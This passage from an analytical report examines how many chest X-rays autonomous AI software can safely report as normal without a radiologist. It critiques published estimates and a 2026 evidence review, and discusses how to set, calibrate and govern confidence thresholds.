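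The share of X-rays that red dot auto-reported also varied between the nine sites, from 3.5% to 30.6%. Most of this variation followed the proportion of normal X-rays, which ranged from 15% to 75%. The exception was a site where radiologists called 42% of X-rays normal but red dot auto-reported only 3.9%. The site supplied just 102 X-rays, so chance may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The paper offers no other explanation.

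A hospital can find its own share without the formula by running the software on last year's X-rays and counting how many score below the threshold. No radiologist has to reread them, because the count doesn't depend on which X-rays are truly normal. In the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, the share was 314 of 1,670, or 18.8%, under every definition of normal.

The formula can predict the share in a new group of patients, but only if the specificity and *p* use the same definition of abnormal. The Dutch specificity of 53% counts any finding as abnormal. Combining it with the 31% of X-rays that had urgent or critical findings would give a predicted share of about 37%, nearly twice the real one.

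### Published estimates

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the most realistic estimate. Annalise's software ran for a year at five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, meaning that it processed X-rays as they were taken but its results did not affect anyone's care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (19.7%) as normal, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. Together, these figures imply that about 47% of the X-rays were abnormal. Smith and colleagues had found that red dot classified a similar share of X-rays requested by GPs as normal, about 20%.

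Most other estimates are retrospective, meaning researchers ran the software on old X-rays. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Lunit's software on X-rays of 5,887 people from three South Korean health screening centres, in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Identification of Normal Chest Radiographs*. *Diagnosis of normal chest radiographs using an autonomous deep-learning algorithm* (Dyer, Dillard and colleagues, 2021) gives another estimate for red dot. All seven of its authors were affiliated with Behold.ai. Annarumma and colleagues (2019) tested a British research system that sorted X-rays into four levels of urgency, the lowest being "normal". The highest figure is for an Indian system described by Subramanian and Jaikumar (2025) in *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays*.

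The second Danish study classed 1,231 of its 1,961 X-rays as remarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* Plesner told RSNA that the software could have reported more than half of the normal X-rays and more than 20% of all the X-rays.

The next table puts these results on one footing. The last column includes the misses, because the software would have reported those X-rays too.

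| Study | Patients | X-rays | Abnormal | Normal X-rays auto-reported | All X-rays auto-reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annarumma and colleagues, 2019 | Hospital, UK | 3,229 | 83% | 71% | 16.9% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | Hospital, Denmark | 1,529 | 72% | 28% | 8.5% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024 | Hospital, Netherlands | 1,670 | 71% | 53% | 18.8% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 2024 | Hospital, Denmark | 1,961 | 63% | Over 50% | Over 20% |
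| Blake and colleagues, 2023 | Hospital and GP, England | 993 | 61% | 67% | 26.7% |
| Dyer and colleagues, 2022 | Nine hospital sites, England | 4,060 | 56% | 40% | 18.5% |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, 2022 | Primary care, Finland | 9,579 | 52% | 36% | 17.8% |
| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | Five hospital sites, UK | 63,083 | About 47% | 35% | 19.7% |
| Dyer and colleagues, 2021 | Hospital and GP, UK | 3,887 | About 41% | 25% | 15.0% |
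| Kumar and colleagues, 2024 | GP and outpatients, England | 522 | 12% | 76% | 66.7% |
| Yoo and colleagues, 2022 | Screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 7% | 43% | 40.2% |
| Subramanian and Jaikumar, 2025 | Mixed, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |

The counts for Annarumma's study and the Indian one come from the 2026 review discussed below. In Annarumma's study, 147 of the 545 X-rays that the software called normal were abnormal, so more than a quarter of its normal reports would have been wrong. Its share of 16.9% therefore doesn't show how many X-rays a hospital could safely report without a radiologist. The error rate is less surprising because the software was meant to set the order of a worklist, and a radiologist would still have read all 545.

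The 99.8% figure for India is no better a guide. It assumes that only 3,033 of about a million X-rays were abnormal and that the software missed a third of them (1,011). These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the study's abstract, which gives a recall (sensitivity) of over 95% and describes use in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where far more than 0.3% of chest X-rays should be abnormal.

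In Yoo and colleagues' study, the share of X-rays that the software auto-reported depended strongly on the threshold. It was 40.2% at a score of 10 out of 100 and 18.5% at a score of 5, which is no higher than the share for the same company's software in the Dutch hospitals. The Korean participants were also unusual for a screening programme, because all of them had had a CT scan within a month of the X-ray and nearly three-quarters were men.

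In Kumar and colleagues' study, 66.7% of X-rays scored below the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the 39% that Blake and colleagues found for general practice patients. Both studies tested qXR in English trusts at the manufacturer's default threshold. They define normal differently, but that cannot explain the gap because the definition does not affect the scores. Kumar's patients may have been healthier. The trusts also ran different versions of the software, 3.2 and 4.0. The newer version caught a cancer that the older one had missed, so it may also flag more X-rays overall. A hospital that based its plans on an older version's share could therefore find that fewer X-rays can be reported without a radiologist after an update.

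### X-rays that studies leave out

Studies usually exclude X-rays that the software can't handle or that are difficult to judge, but someone still has to report them. Schalekamp and colleagues left out 410 bedside X-rays, X-rays of children and incomplete images. Including these in the total lowers the auto-reported share from 18.8% to 15.1%.

The study also left out 462 repeat X-rays of patients it had already included. The software might have reported some of these, but people who have two chest X-rays within a fortnight are often ill. If it had reported none, the share would be 12.4%.

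Including difficult X-rays in the test barely changes the number the software can report, but it lowers the percentage. Dyer and colleagues' 2022 study included the front-to-back views that radiographers take of patients who can't stand. The Red dot software auto-reported 3.6% of these and 20.9% of the standard views. To estimate its own percentage, a hospital should divide the number of X-rays the software could report in a year by all the chest X-rays it takes in that year, even if the vendor's brochure uses a different total.

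### The 2026 evidence assessment

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, published in January 2026, is a rapid evidence assessment, a quicker and less exhaustive form of systematic review. It pooled 11 studies and found that the share of X-rays reported automatically ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, with an average of 42.3%. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8% and the pooled specificity 94.8%, with a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 53.0% to 99.7%. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low but still concluded that the software is "ready to be implemented in clinical practice".

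The shares and the specificity in the review are both unreliable. The 28.0% share it lists for the first Danish study is the proportion of normal X-rays, not of all X-rays, that ChestLink auto-reported. The Dutch and Korean entries contain the same mistake. The 39.3% listed for East Kent is the proportion of X-rays in the sample that were normal, regardless of what the software reported. The review lists 20.3% for Annarumma, but its own counts give 16.9%.

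| Study | Share in the review | Share from the counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, 2023 | 28.0% | 8.5% |
| Netherlands | 53.0% | 18.8% |
| East Kent | 39.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | 42.9% | 40.2% |
| Annarumma and colleagues | 20.3% | 16.9% |

The true range therefore starts at 8.5%, well below 15.0%. The 42.3% that the reviewers call a weighted average is actually the unweighted average of the twelve percentages in their table (one study supplied two sets of X-rays), so a test on 810 X-rays counts as much as one on 1.3 million. Correcting the five shares lowers the unweighted average to 36%. For the eight sets from hospital patients, it is 21%, which agrees well with Storey and colleagues.

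The pooled specificity has a bigger problem. Nine of the twelve specificities in the review's table are below 80%, and their median is 71%, so 94.8% does not describe a typical study. One of the three high values is the 98.3% listed for Dyer and colleagues' 2021 study, and it is almost certainly wrong. Keski-Filppula and colleagues report that the software in that study auto-reported 584 X-rays, that 97.7% of these were normal, and that they made up 24.9% of all the confirmed normal X-rays. The arithmetic is then:

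- normal X-rays auto-reported = 584 × 97.7% ≈ 571
- all normal X-rays = 571 ÷ 24.9% ≈ 2,290
- normal X-rays kept for a radiologist ≈ 2,290 − 571 ≈ 1,720

The review counts only ten normal X-rays as kept for a radiologist, apparently on the assumption that the 15% of X-rays the software called normal were nearly all the normal ones. A specificity of 24.9% also makes much more sense for red dot, which reached 40% in the 2022 study.

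We can estimate how much this matters with a simple average. Models that pool specificities usually work with log-odds, ln(specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)), which spread out values near 100%. A specificity of 70% has log-odds of 0.8, while the Indian study's 99.9996% has log-odds of 12.4. Averaging the twelve log-odds and converting the result back to a percentage comes close to the published figure, so this method can be used in place of the full model.

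| Specificities included in the average | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All twelve, as the review lists them | 94% |
| All twelve, with Dyer's corrected to 24.9% | 91% |
| The same, without the Indian and Moscow studies | 57% |

Correcting Dyer alone lowers the pooled specificity by about three percentage points. Most of the rest depends on two studies that the review lists at 100% specificity. The Indian study has the problems described above. In the Moscow study, the software supposedly kept no normal X-rays for a radiologist, out of 315,201, and no other software in the table comes near that. The study also lists 45% of X-rays as abnormal in a preventive programme, although the reviewers cite 1% to 20% as the usual range. It may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software kept for a radiologist.

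To test whether extreme results had distorted the average, the reviewers removed the two studies with the best combined sensitivity and specificity, Moscow's and Dyer's. The pooled specificity rose to 97.5%. Removing two of the three highest specificities should have lowered it, so this check is not reassuring.

The reviewers also had a stake in the result. They work mainly at the Moscow health department's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine, and their first author, Yuriy Vasilev, was first author of the Moscow study. They rated that study as having a low risk of bias and treated its share of 54.8% as a "practically expected benchmark".

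A hospital that relied on the review could badly overestimate how many X-rays it could report without a radiologist. For 10,000 patients, 45% of whom have an abnormal X-ray, the review's summary table gives a prediction of 5,214 X-rays correctly reported as normal and 99 abnormal ones missed, which together make up 53% of the total. In Storey and colleagues' trial, where about 47% of X-rays were abnormal, the share reported without a radiologist was 20%.

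### Why the share of X-rays is not the share of time

Removing 20% of X-rays would probably save less than 20% of the reading time, because those X-rays are likely to be quicker to read than the others. Schalekamp and colleagues point out that radiologists read chest X-rays quickly and normal ones faster still, so the real saving would be smaller than the 15% they calculated. The software also picks out the most obviously normal X-rays, which are likely to be the quickest to read.

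Good reading times for chest X-rays are scarce, but *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives them for breast screening. The AI software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others, so the tagged examinations took up about 43% of the reading time. The tag itself may have encouraged radiologists to read faster, in which case normal examinations would take up a somewhat larger share of the time without it.

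Write *s* for the auto-reported share and *r* for the time an auto-reported X-ray would have taken, relative to one of the others. Then:

share of reading time saved = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

The mammography ratio of 39 to 67 gives an *r* of 0.58, so auto-reporting 20% of X-rays would save about 13% of the reading time. If an obviously normal chest X-ray takes a quarter as long to read as the others, the saving falls to 6%.

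Kumar and colleagues suggest that if the software classified half of the X-rays as normal, radiologists could save two hours of a four-hour reporting session. This assumes that every X-ray takes the same time to report. With the mammography ratio, the saving would be just under an hour and a half. In their example, radiographers would read the X-rays instead, so part of the work would just move to other staff.

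At the hospital mentioned earlier, a fifth of a year's chest X-rays is about 29,000. If a radiologist would otherwise spend 30 seconds on each, the hospital would save about 240 hours a year, or six to seven weeks of one person's full-time work. Checking the software would take some of that time. Rereading a random tenth of the auto-reported X-rays at the same speed would take 24 hours, and a careful search for subtle disease would take longer. Radiologists would also have to answer GPs who want a second opinion on an autonomous report, and investigate any misses that were discovered.

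Patients may notice a larger difference than radiologists do, because most of the wait for a report is time in a queue. Only one study in the 2026 review, from Singapore, compared times. The software's result arrived on average 819 minutes (more than 13 hours) before the radiologist's approved report, and almost none of that gap can have been reading time.

The X-rays left for radiologists would also be harder on average. If the mammography ratio applied and a fifth of the X-rays were removed, the mean reading time would rise by about 9%. A department that sets targets for the number of reports per session would need to lower them, or its radiologists would have less time for each of the X-rays most likely to show disease.

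## Setting the confidence threshold

A lower threshold means fewer missed abnormalities, but also fewer X-rays that the software can report alone. The main evidence on where to set it comes from the second Danish study by Plesner's group, which found that the software's misses were more serious than radiologists'. The software therefore has to be more sensitive than radiologists are, but the study had too few abnormal X-rays to prove a sensitivity of 99.9%. Other hospitals can't simply copy the study's thresholds, because the same threshold misses more disease in some groups of patients than in others.

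### The trade-off in the second Danish study

Plesner and colleagues collected one chest X-ray from each of 1,961 consecutive adult patients at four Danish hospitals in the first twelve days of January 2020. The patients' median age was 72. Two chest radiologists, who did not know the software's results, classed 1,231 of the X-rays as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable. The software, version 2.2 of Annalise's Enterprise CXR, can detect up to 124 findings, 39 of them unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie. The researchers used it off-label, applying the highest-score rule to the other 85 findings.

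To set a threshold for a given sensitivity, one can sort the 1,231 remarkable X-rays by score and find the point that leaves only the allowed number of misses below it, which is one for 99.9% and twelve for 99.0%. The specificity is then the share of the 730 unremarkable X-rays that score below that point. The table shows the result at four sensitivities. The specificity in the last row comes from the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, and the numbers of misses are calculated from the sensitivities.

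| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays auto-reported | Remarkable X-rays missed | All X-rays auto-reported | Autonomous normal reports that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 180 (9.2%) | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 356 (18.2%) | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 24 | 409 (20.9%) | 5.9% |
| 95.4% | 461 (63.2%) | 57 | 518 (26.4%) | 11.0% |

(Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* gives slightly smaller workload reductions of 9.1%, 17.5% and 19.6% for the first three rows, because those figures leave out the misses.)

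Each step down the table saves less work for each extra miss. At the strictest threshold, the software auto-reports 179 unremarkable X-rays with one miss. Moving to 99.0% adds 165 unremarkable X-rays and 11 misses, or 15 X-rays per extra miss. The step to 98.0% adds only about three per extra miss and the step to 95.4% about two, so a hospital would need a good reason to go below 99.0%.

### Comparing the seriousness of misses

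The radiologists' original reports missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. Plesner and colleagues set the software's threshold so that it also missed 158, which ruled out the number of misses as an explanation for any difference in their seriousness. One chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report.

According to RSNA, a miss was critical if the grader would have called the referring doctor immediately, checked the patient's file to see whether someone had already acted on the finding, or written that the patient needed follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if the grader would have expected the finding to lead to clinical action, and clinically insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but needed no action.

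| Grade | Missed by the software | Missed by the reports | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) | 0.46 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) | 0.11 |
| Total | 158 | 158 | |

At the same sensitivity as radiologists' reports, the software had almost twice as many critical misses, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Plesner attributes it to the software's lack of clinical context. Software that only matched radiologists' sensitivity would therefore lower the standard of care. At a sensitivity of 95.4%, the software had the same number of critical misses as the reports, and at higher sensitivities it had no more than that.

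Lowering the threshold seems to reduce critical misses less than minor ones. As sensitivity rose from 87.2% to 95.4%, total misses fell by 64%, from 158 to 57, while critical misses fell by 48%, from 27 to 14. The numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, critical findings are over-represented among the abnormal X-rays with the lowest scores, where lowering the threshold helps least.

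RSNA describes four patients with critical findings that the software, the report or both had missed.

| Patient | Finding | Radiologist's report | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, 49 | Recent rib fracture, barely visible | Missed | Missed at 99.9%, 99.0% and 98.0% |
| Woman, 30 | Enlarged lymph nodes at the roots of the lungs | Missed | Kept at all three |
| Woman, 67 | Tumour that looked like a harmless pleural plaque | Found, and patient referred for CT | Missed at 98.0% only |
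| Man, 64 | Catheter that may have entered the wrong vein | Missed | Missed at 98.0% only |

Only the 67-year-old woman would clearly have been worse off with autonomous reporting. She had a CT scan because a radiologist read her X-ray, but at the 98.0% threshold the software would have reported it as normal. The software did better than the radiologist's report on the 30-year-old's lymph nodes, but that alone would not have helped her, because it would have left her X-ray for a radiologist, and the radiologist who reported it had missed them.

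### Why matching radiologists is not enough

A hospital's total misses would be the software's misses plus those that radiologists still make on the X-rays the software leaves for them to read. The software, at a threshold with 95.4% sensitivity, and the radiologists each made 14 critical misses, but these equal counts don't show that the threshold is safe.

In a simulation that takes X-rays away from radiologists who have already read them, the software and radiologists together can never be more sensitive than the radiologists were alone, because the software can lose cases they found but can't add new ones. Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, make this point about breast screening in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023).

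The Danish results are detailed enough for a rough estimate of that loss. Plesner and colleagues compared the critical misses with McNemar's test, which depends only on the X-rays that one reader missed and the other did not. If both missed *k* of the same critical cases, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|27 − 14| − 1)² ÷ (27 + 14 − 2*k*)

If the software and the radiologists had missed none of the same cases, the P value would be 0.06. The published value of 0.01 requires nine or ten shared misses. So the software missed about 17 critical cases that the radiologists found, while the radiologists missed only four or five that the software would not have reported as normal.

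At the 95.4% threshold, there can be at most ten shared misses, because lowering the threshold only removes misses. So the hospital would have at least 14 + 14 − 10 = 18 critical misses in total, compared with 14 when radiologists read everything. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining X-rays as before. They might find more abnormalities with extra time for each one, but the study did not test that.

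At the strictest threshold, the software's only miss in this sample was the rib fracture, which the radiologist had also missed, so using the software would not have added any misses. This is a better argument for a very strict threshold than the comparison at 95.4%, but it depends on one patient.

### What 1,231 abnormal X-rays can prove

One miss in 1,231 is a sensitivity of 99.92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.55% to just under 100%. In 10,000 abnormal X-rays, the threshold might miss almost none or as many as 45. One more patient in the sample like the woman with the rib fracture would have lowered the sensitivity to 99.8%. The other estimates are steadier because they are based on more misses. The interval is 98.3% to 99.5% for the 99.0% estimate and 97.1% to 98.7% for the 98.0% estimate.

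The rule of three, used earlier to judge Oxipit's claim of zero errors, also shows how large a study would have to be. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* abnormal X-rays is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

If a system misses a fraction *r* of abnormal X-rays, the chance that it misses none in a test of *n* abnormal X-rays falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A test with no misses therefore puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. Supporting a sensitivity of 99.9% means ruling out miss rates above 0.1%, which takes 3,000 abnormal X-rays without a miss. Each miss raises the number required.

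| Misses found | Abnormal X-rays needed to support 99.9% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

With one miss, the Danish study would have needed nearly four times as many abnormal X-rays as it had. Experts also have to read the normal X-rays to find the abnormal ones. Finding 3,000 abnormal X-rays would require reading about 4,800 in total at the Danish rate of abnormality, or about 43,000 in a screening programme where 7% are abnormal.

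Another weakness is that the thresholds and the results appear to come from the same X-rays. The abstract mentions no separate set for choosing thresholds. The researchers therefore chose the sensitivities in the first table and measured only the specificities. A fair test would fix the threshold first and then measure sensitivity and specificity on new patients.

This makes the software look better than it is, especially when the threshold is strict. The scores of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays, put in order, leave 1,232 gaps (including the two ends), and the score of a new abnormal X-ray from similar patients is equally likely to fall into any of them. If the researchers set the 99.9% threshold as high as they could while leaving one abnormal X-ray below it, two of the gaps lie below the threshold. The expected miss rate is then 2 ÷ 1,232, or 0.16%, which is twice the rate in the study. At 98.0%,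 the same calculation gives 25 expected misses instead of 24, which makes little difference.

*Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026), a paper about outlining structures on scans, gives a general correction for this. To keep the average miss rate in new patients at or below a target *α*, the number of misses among *n* abnormal X-rays must be no more than:

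(*n* + 1) × *α* − 1

For a target of 0.1% and 1,231 abnormal X-rays, this gives 0.23, so no misses are allowed. The researchers would have had to lower the threshold until the software kept even the X-ray with the rib fracture. For targets of 1% and 2%, the limits are 11 and 23 misses, each one fewer than in the study. For a target of 0.1%, the correction requires at least 999 abnormal X-rays. The rule of three requires more because it gives 95% confidence in a single threshold, while the correction controls only the average miss rate over many repetitions.

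Other researchers have used a threshold chosen before the test. The developers of a breast-screening system chose its threshold on validation data to reach 99% sensitivity, according to RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 920 emergency patients, used a threshold of 50 out of 100 that the manufacturer had already fixed. This avoids the bias of choosing a threshold on the test data, but the researchers could not see scores of 50 or below, so they could not test a lower threshold. A hospital should insist on access to all the scores, since it can't check or change a threshold without them.

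Plesner told RSNA that someone needs to test one of the suggested thresholds prospectively before hospitals adopt the method widely. Such a trial would avoid the bias from reusing the X-rays, but it would need several thousand abnormal X-rays to show a sensitivity of 99.9%.

### Calibrating the threshold for each hospital

Differences in X-ray machines and in how hospitals process their images can shift the software's scores up or down. Smith and colleagues report that Behold.ai accounted for this by setting a separate threshold for red dot at each of two NHS trusts. Kodak machines took nearly half of the X-rays from Calderdale and Huddersfield but none of those from Somerset.

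Before red dot went live, the company collected 1,004 X-rays from Somerset and 984 from Calderdale and Huddersfield. It ran the software on each set, calculated a threshold from the scores, and kept those X-rays out of the training data and the later study. The Somerset sample dated from July and August 2021, about 16 months before the software went live there, so a new machine or a change in the patients could have made it out of date.

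The published error rates are for adjusted thresholds, not the ones that the trusts used. In live use, red dot auto-reported different shares of X-rays at the two sites. For the study, the company adjusted both thresholds afterwards so that red dot would have auto-reported 20% at each site. At those thresholds, it would have made 36 errors among 930 auto-reported X-rays.

A sample of about 1,000 X-rays is big enough to estimate the share of the workload that falls below the threshold. If 20% of the sample does, the true share is probably between 17.5% and 22.5%. But the sample is far too small to establish a very high sensitivity. If 450 of the X-rays are abnormal and the software misses none, the rule of three puts the lower 95% confidence limit for sensitivity at only 99.3%. If it misses five, the estimate is 98.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.4% to 99.6%.

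Auto-reporting the same share of X-rays at every hospital would be risky, because hospitals with more disease would need looser thresholds. Based on the Danish results, auto-reporting 20% of X-rays where 45% are abnormal would require a threshold between 99.9% and 99.0%, and the software would miss between 5 and 45 abnormal X-rays per 10,000 X-rays. Where 70% are abnormal, the threshold would be between 98.0% and 95.4%, and the software would miss between 140 and 322. The two trusts in Smith and colleagues' study had similar error rates when 20% of X-rays were auto-reported, but both samples were of GP patients with an average age in the early sixties.

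A hospital can also use local X-rays to limit errors directly. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, describes doing this for head CT at Massachusetts General Hospital. The method tests a range of thresholds on labelled local scans, calculates a confidence interval for the error rate at each, and picks a threshold where the upper end of the interval is within the target. With 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them auto-reported, a guaranteed negative predictive value of 95% would allow at most four errors. A guarantee of 99% would be impossible even with no errors, because the upper end of the interval would still be 1.5%, above the 1% allowed.

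The guarantee also depends on the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues set their thresholds using 3,000 scans labelled from radiology reports. The negative predictive value met its target on other scans labelled the same way, but not on 827 that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled carefully. They attribute the shortfall to disease that the reports had missed, which made the local patients look healthier than they were. Chest X-rays would have the same problem, since the Danish reports missed 158 of 1,231 remarkable X-rays. Experts should therefore reread the X-rays a hospital uses for calibration.

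A threshold set on a very small sample can miss its target sensitivity even when the labels are good. In *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, Google researchers used 200 X-rays for each of four scenarios to set thresholds for 95% sensitivity. The published results imply that the actual sensitivity in six test collections ranged from about 90% to 98%. The 90% was for tuberculosis, measured on the remaining X-rays from the same collection that had supplied the 200 used to set the threshold.

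Breast-screening researchers have used much larger samples. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* describes a San Francisco hospital that analysed over 114,000 old mammograms to tune the thresholds of software that only decides which women to see sooner. If 0.7% of those mammograms showed cancer, as in an American study that Fan and colleagues analysed, even that archive would contain only about 800 cancers, too few to support a sensitivity of 99.9%.

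### One threshold in four settings

The next table applies the Danish 99.0% threshold, which has a specificity of 47.1%, to 10,000 X-rays in each of four settings. The abnormality rates for the first three settings come from the East Kent study, and the 7% rate for screening comes from the South Korean study.

| | Emergency | Inpatients | General practice | Screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
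| Abnormal X-rays | 6,300 | 7,800 | 4,300 | 700 |
| Missed | 63 | 78 | 43 | 7 |
| Normal and auto-reported | 1,743 | 1,036 | 2,685 | 4,380 |
| Auto-reported share | 18.1% | 11.1% | 27.3% | 43.9% |
| Autonomous normal reports that are wrong | 3.5% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Autonomous reporting would perform worst for inpatients on every measure, saving the least work, missing the most abnormalities and producing the least trustworthy normal reports. The 99.9% threshold would reduce expected misses to about six for emergency patients, eight for inpatients, four in general practice and one in screening, but it would also roughly halve the share of X-rays reported automatically in each group.

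The table is calculated as if the threshold had the same sensitivity everywhere, which is probably wrong. Dyer and colleagues' counts for red dot at nine NHS sites show a large difference by age at a single threshold.

| Age | Abnormal X-rays | Missed | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 | 339 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 50 to 69 | 732 | 10 | 98.6% |
| 70 and over | 1,179 | 0 | 100% |

The paper reports no significant variation in performance between age groups, as measured by negative predictive value and AUC. Negative predictive value obscures the difference in the share of abnormal X-rays missed, because far more of the younger patients were healthy. Red dot missed about one in 19 abnormal X-rays in people under 50 and none in people over 70, whose X-rays it hardly ever auto-reported. It also missed 28 of about 1,760 abnormal X-rays of patients who could stand for the usual view,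 but none of about 490 taken from front to back, mostly of sicker patients.

Abnormalities in younger or fitter people are probably more often small and isolated, in a chest that otherwise looks healthy. The table of four settings therefore probably overstates misses among inpatients and understates them in screening. If a screening programme mainly examined people under 50, and red dot had the same sensitivity there as in Dyer's sample, red dot would miss about 37 abnormal X-rays in 10,000 instead of seven.

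Error rates may also differ between hospitals, though small samples make this hard to judge. At one of Dyer's sites, 13 of about 196 auto-reported X-rays were abnormal, and at another none of about 121 were, though comparing the worst site with one of the best exaggerates the difference. The paper also lists a negative predictive value of 100% for a site where red dot auto-reported only about 14 X-rays. Even with no errors in that sample, the true error rate could still be about one in five. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that red dot would perform well in any NHS institution.

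### Whether the tolerable miss rate should vary

Fan and colleagues' method gives one answer. It treats the choice of threshold as a trade between missed disease and correctly identified healthy patients. The hospital should loosen the threshold only while each extra miss brings enough extra normal X-rays to be worth it. With *p* as the share of X-rays that are abnormal:

extra normal X-rays per extra miss = (gain in specificity ÷ loss of sensitivity) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

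Moving from the Danish 99.9% threshold to the 99.0% one raises specificity by 22.6 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 0.9 points. In the four settings above, for each extra abnormal X-ray missed, the software would autonomously report about 7 more normal X-rays among inpatients, 15 in emergency care, 33 in general practice and 330 in screening. A hospital that considered one miss as bad as having to read 100 normal X-rays would use the 99.9% threshold everywhere except in screening.

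That value is difficult to choose. For American breast screening, Fan and colleagues use an estimate of 162, derived from how radiologists behave, which means that identifying one woman with cancer is worth as much as correctly identifying 162 without it. That figure can't be applied directly to chest X-rays. A healthy woman correctly identified in breast screening avoids a recall for more tests, while a healthy chest X-ray patient usually avoids a wait for a report, and many abnormalities on chest X-rays are much less serious than cancer. The hospital and its other patients also gain the reading time, while the patient whose disease is missed bears the harm.

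A screening participant with a tumour could reasonably object to a looser threshold, because the chance that the software misses it depends on sensitivity, not on how many other participants are healthy. At the 95.4% threshold, only about 0.5% of autonomous normal reports in screening would be wrong, compared with 0.7% in emergency care at the 99.9% threshold. But the software would miss 4.6% of abnormal X-rays in screening and 0.1% in emergency care, so it would be 46 times more likely to miss a given person's disease at the looser threshold.

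The threshold should also depend on what happens after the report. An emergency doctor usually looks at the X-ray and examines the patient, but a missed collapsed lung can become dangerous within hours. Inpatients often have further imaging, which gives the hospital another chance to find the disease. A GP may never see the image, and a normal report could delay a cancer referral by months. There is therefore a strong case for a stricter threshold in general practice than its lower rate of disease alone would suggest. People screened without symptoms have little reason to come back early if disease is missed.

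A looser threshold is easier to defend if a radiologist will soon check the result. At a Singapore clinic described in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, the doctor can act immediately on an X-ray that Lunit's software classifies as normal, but a radiologist still reports it by the next day. A missed abnormality there could go unnoticed for a day, rather than the years possible when the autonomous report is final.

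### Who should set the threshold

*Triage with AI*, a 2025 breast-screening preprint that analysed 114,229 mammograms, calls it "presently unclear" how to determine a threshold for this kind of software. For chest X-rays, the obvious standard is that the software should miss no more than radiologists do, but estimates of how much radiologists miss vary too widely to give a usable limit. In the Danish study, reports missed critical or clinically significant findings on 58 of 1,961 X-rays, or about 300 per 10,000. Topff and colleagues, who used a less thorough search, confirmed only about 14 clinically relevant misses per 10,000. A vendor free to choose between these benchmarks could make almost any threshold look acceptable.

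In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) argue that hospitals should not treat a vendor's threshold as the best one for every site. They expect every hospital to test the software on its own patients. They think a hospital may also adjust the threshold if the product and the hospital's governance rules allow it, but they think retraining the software will almost always require the vendor's involvement and a regulatory review. They want each hospital to name who owns the software locally and who can switch it off.

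Local control has a risk, because the department that chooses the threshold also benefits from the reading time the threshold saves. When the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, they raised a more basic objection, that there were no research-based criteria for ensuring that such software works across different sites (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

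It would be sensible to divide responsibility for the threshold according to what each party can measure. A regulator or professional body could set the maximum rate of critical misses for each care setting, after consulting patients and the GPs who rely on the reports. The manufacturer would have to show that its software stays within that limit on several thousand abnormal X-rays that it had not used to choose the threshold. Hospitals could then make the threshold stricter but not looser. Three critical misses in a local sample of 1,000 X-rays would be a good reason to make it stricter, but finding none would be a very weak reason to loosen it.

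## Which abnormalities were missed and how serious they were

Most of the abnormalities missed in X-rays that software classified as normal with high confidence were minor, such as old rib fractures, slightly enlarged hearts and faint shadows that radiologists often disagree about. But red dot, qXR, Lunit's software and the Annalise tool each missed at least one tumour or suspected tumour, and ChestLink missed a pneumonia. None of the studies followed patients to find out whether such misses would do harm.

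### Misses by kind

The Midlands results in the table come from a conference talk in December 2024. Sonam Vadera and colleagues compared ChestLink's results with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The total number of misses can't be compared between rows because each study defined "abnormal" differently.

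| Study and product | Auto-reported | Misses | What the software missed | Severity given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
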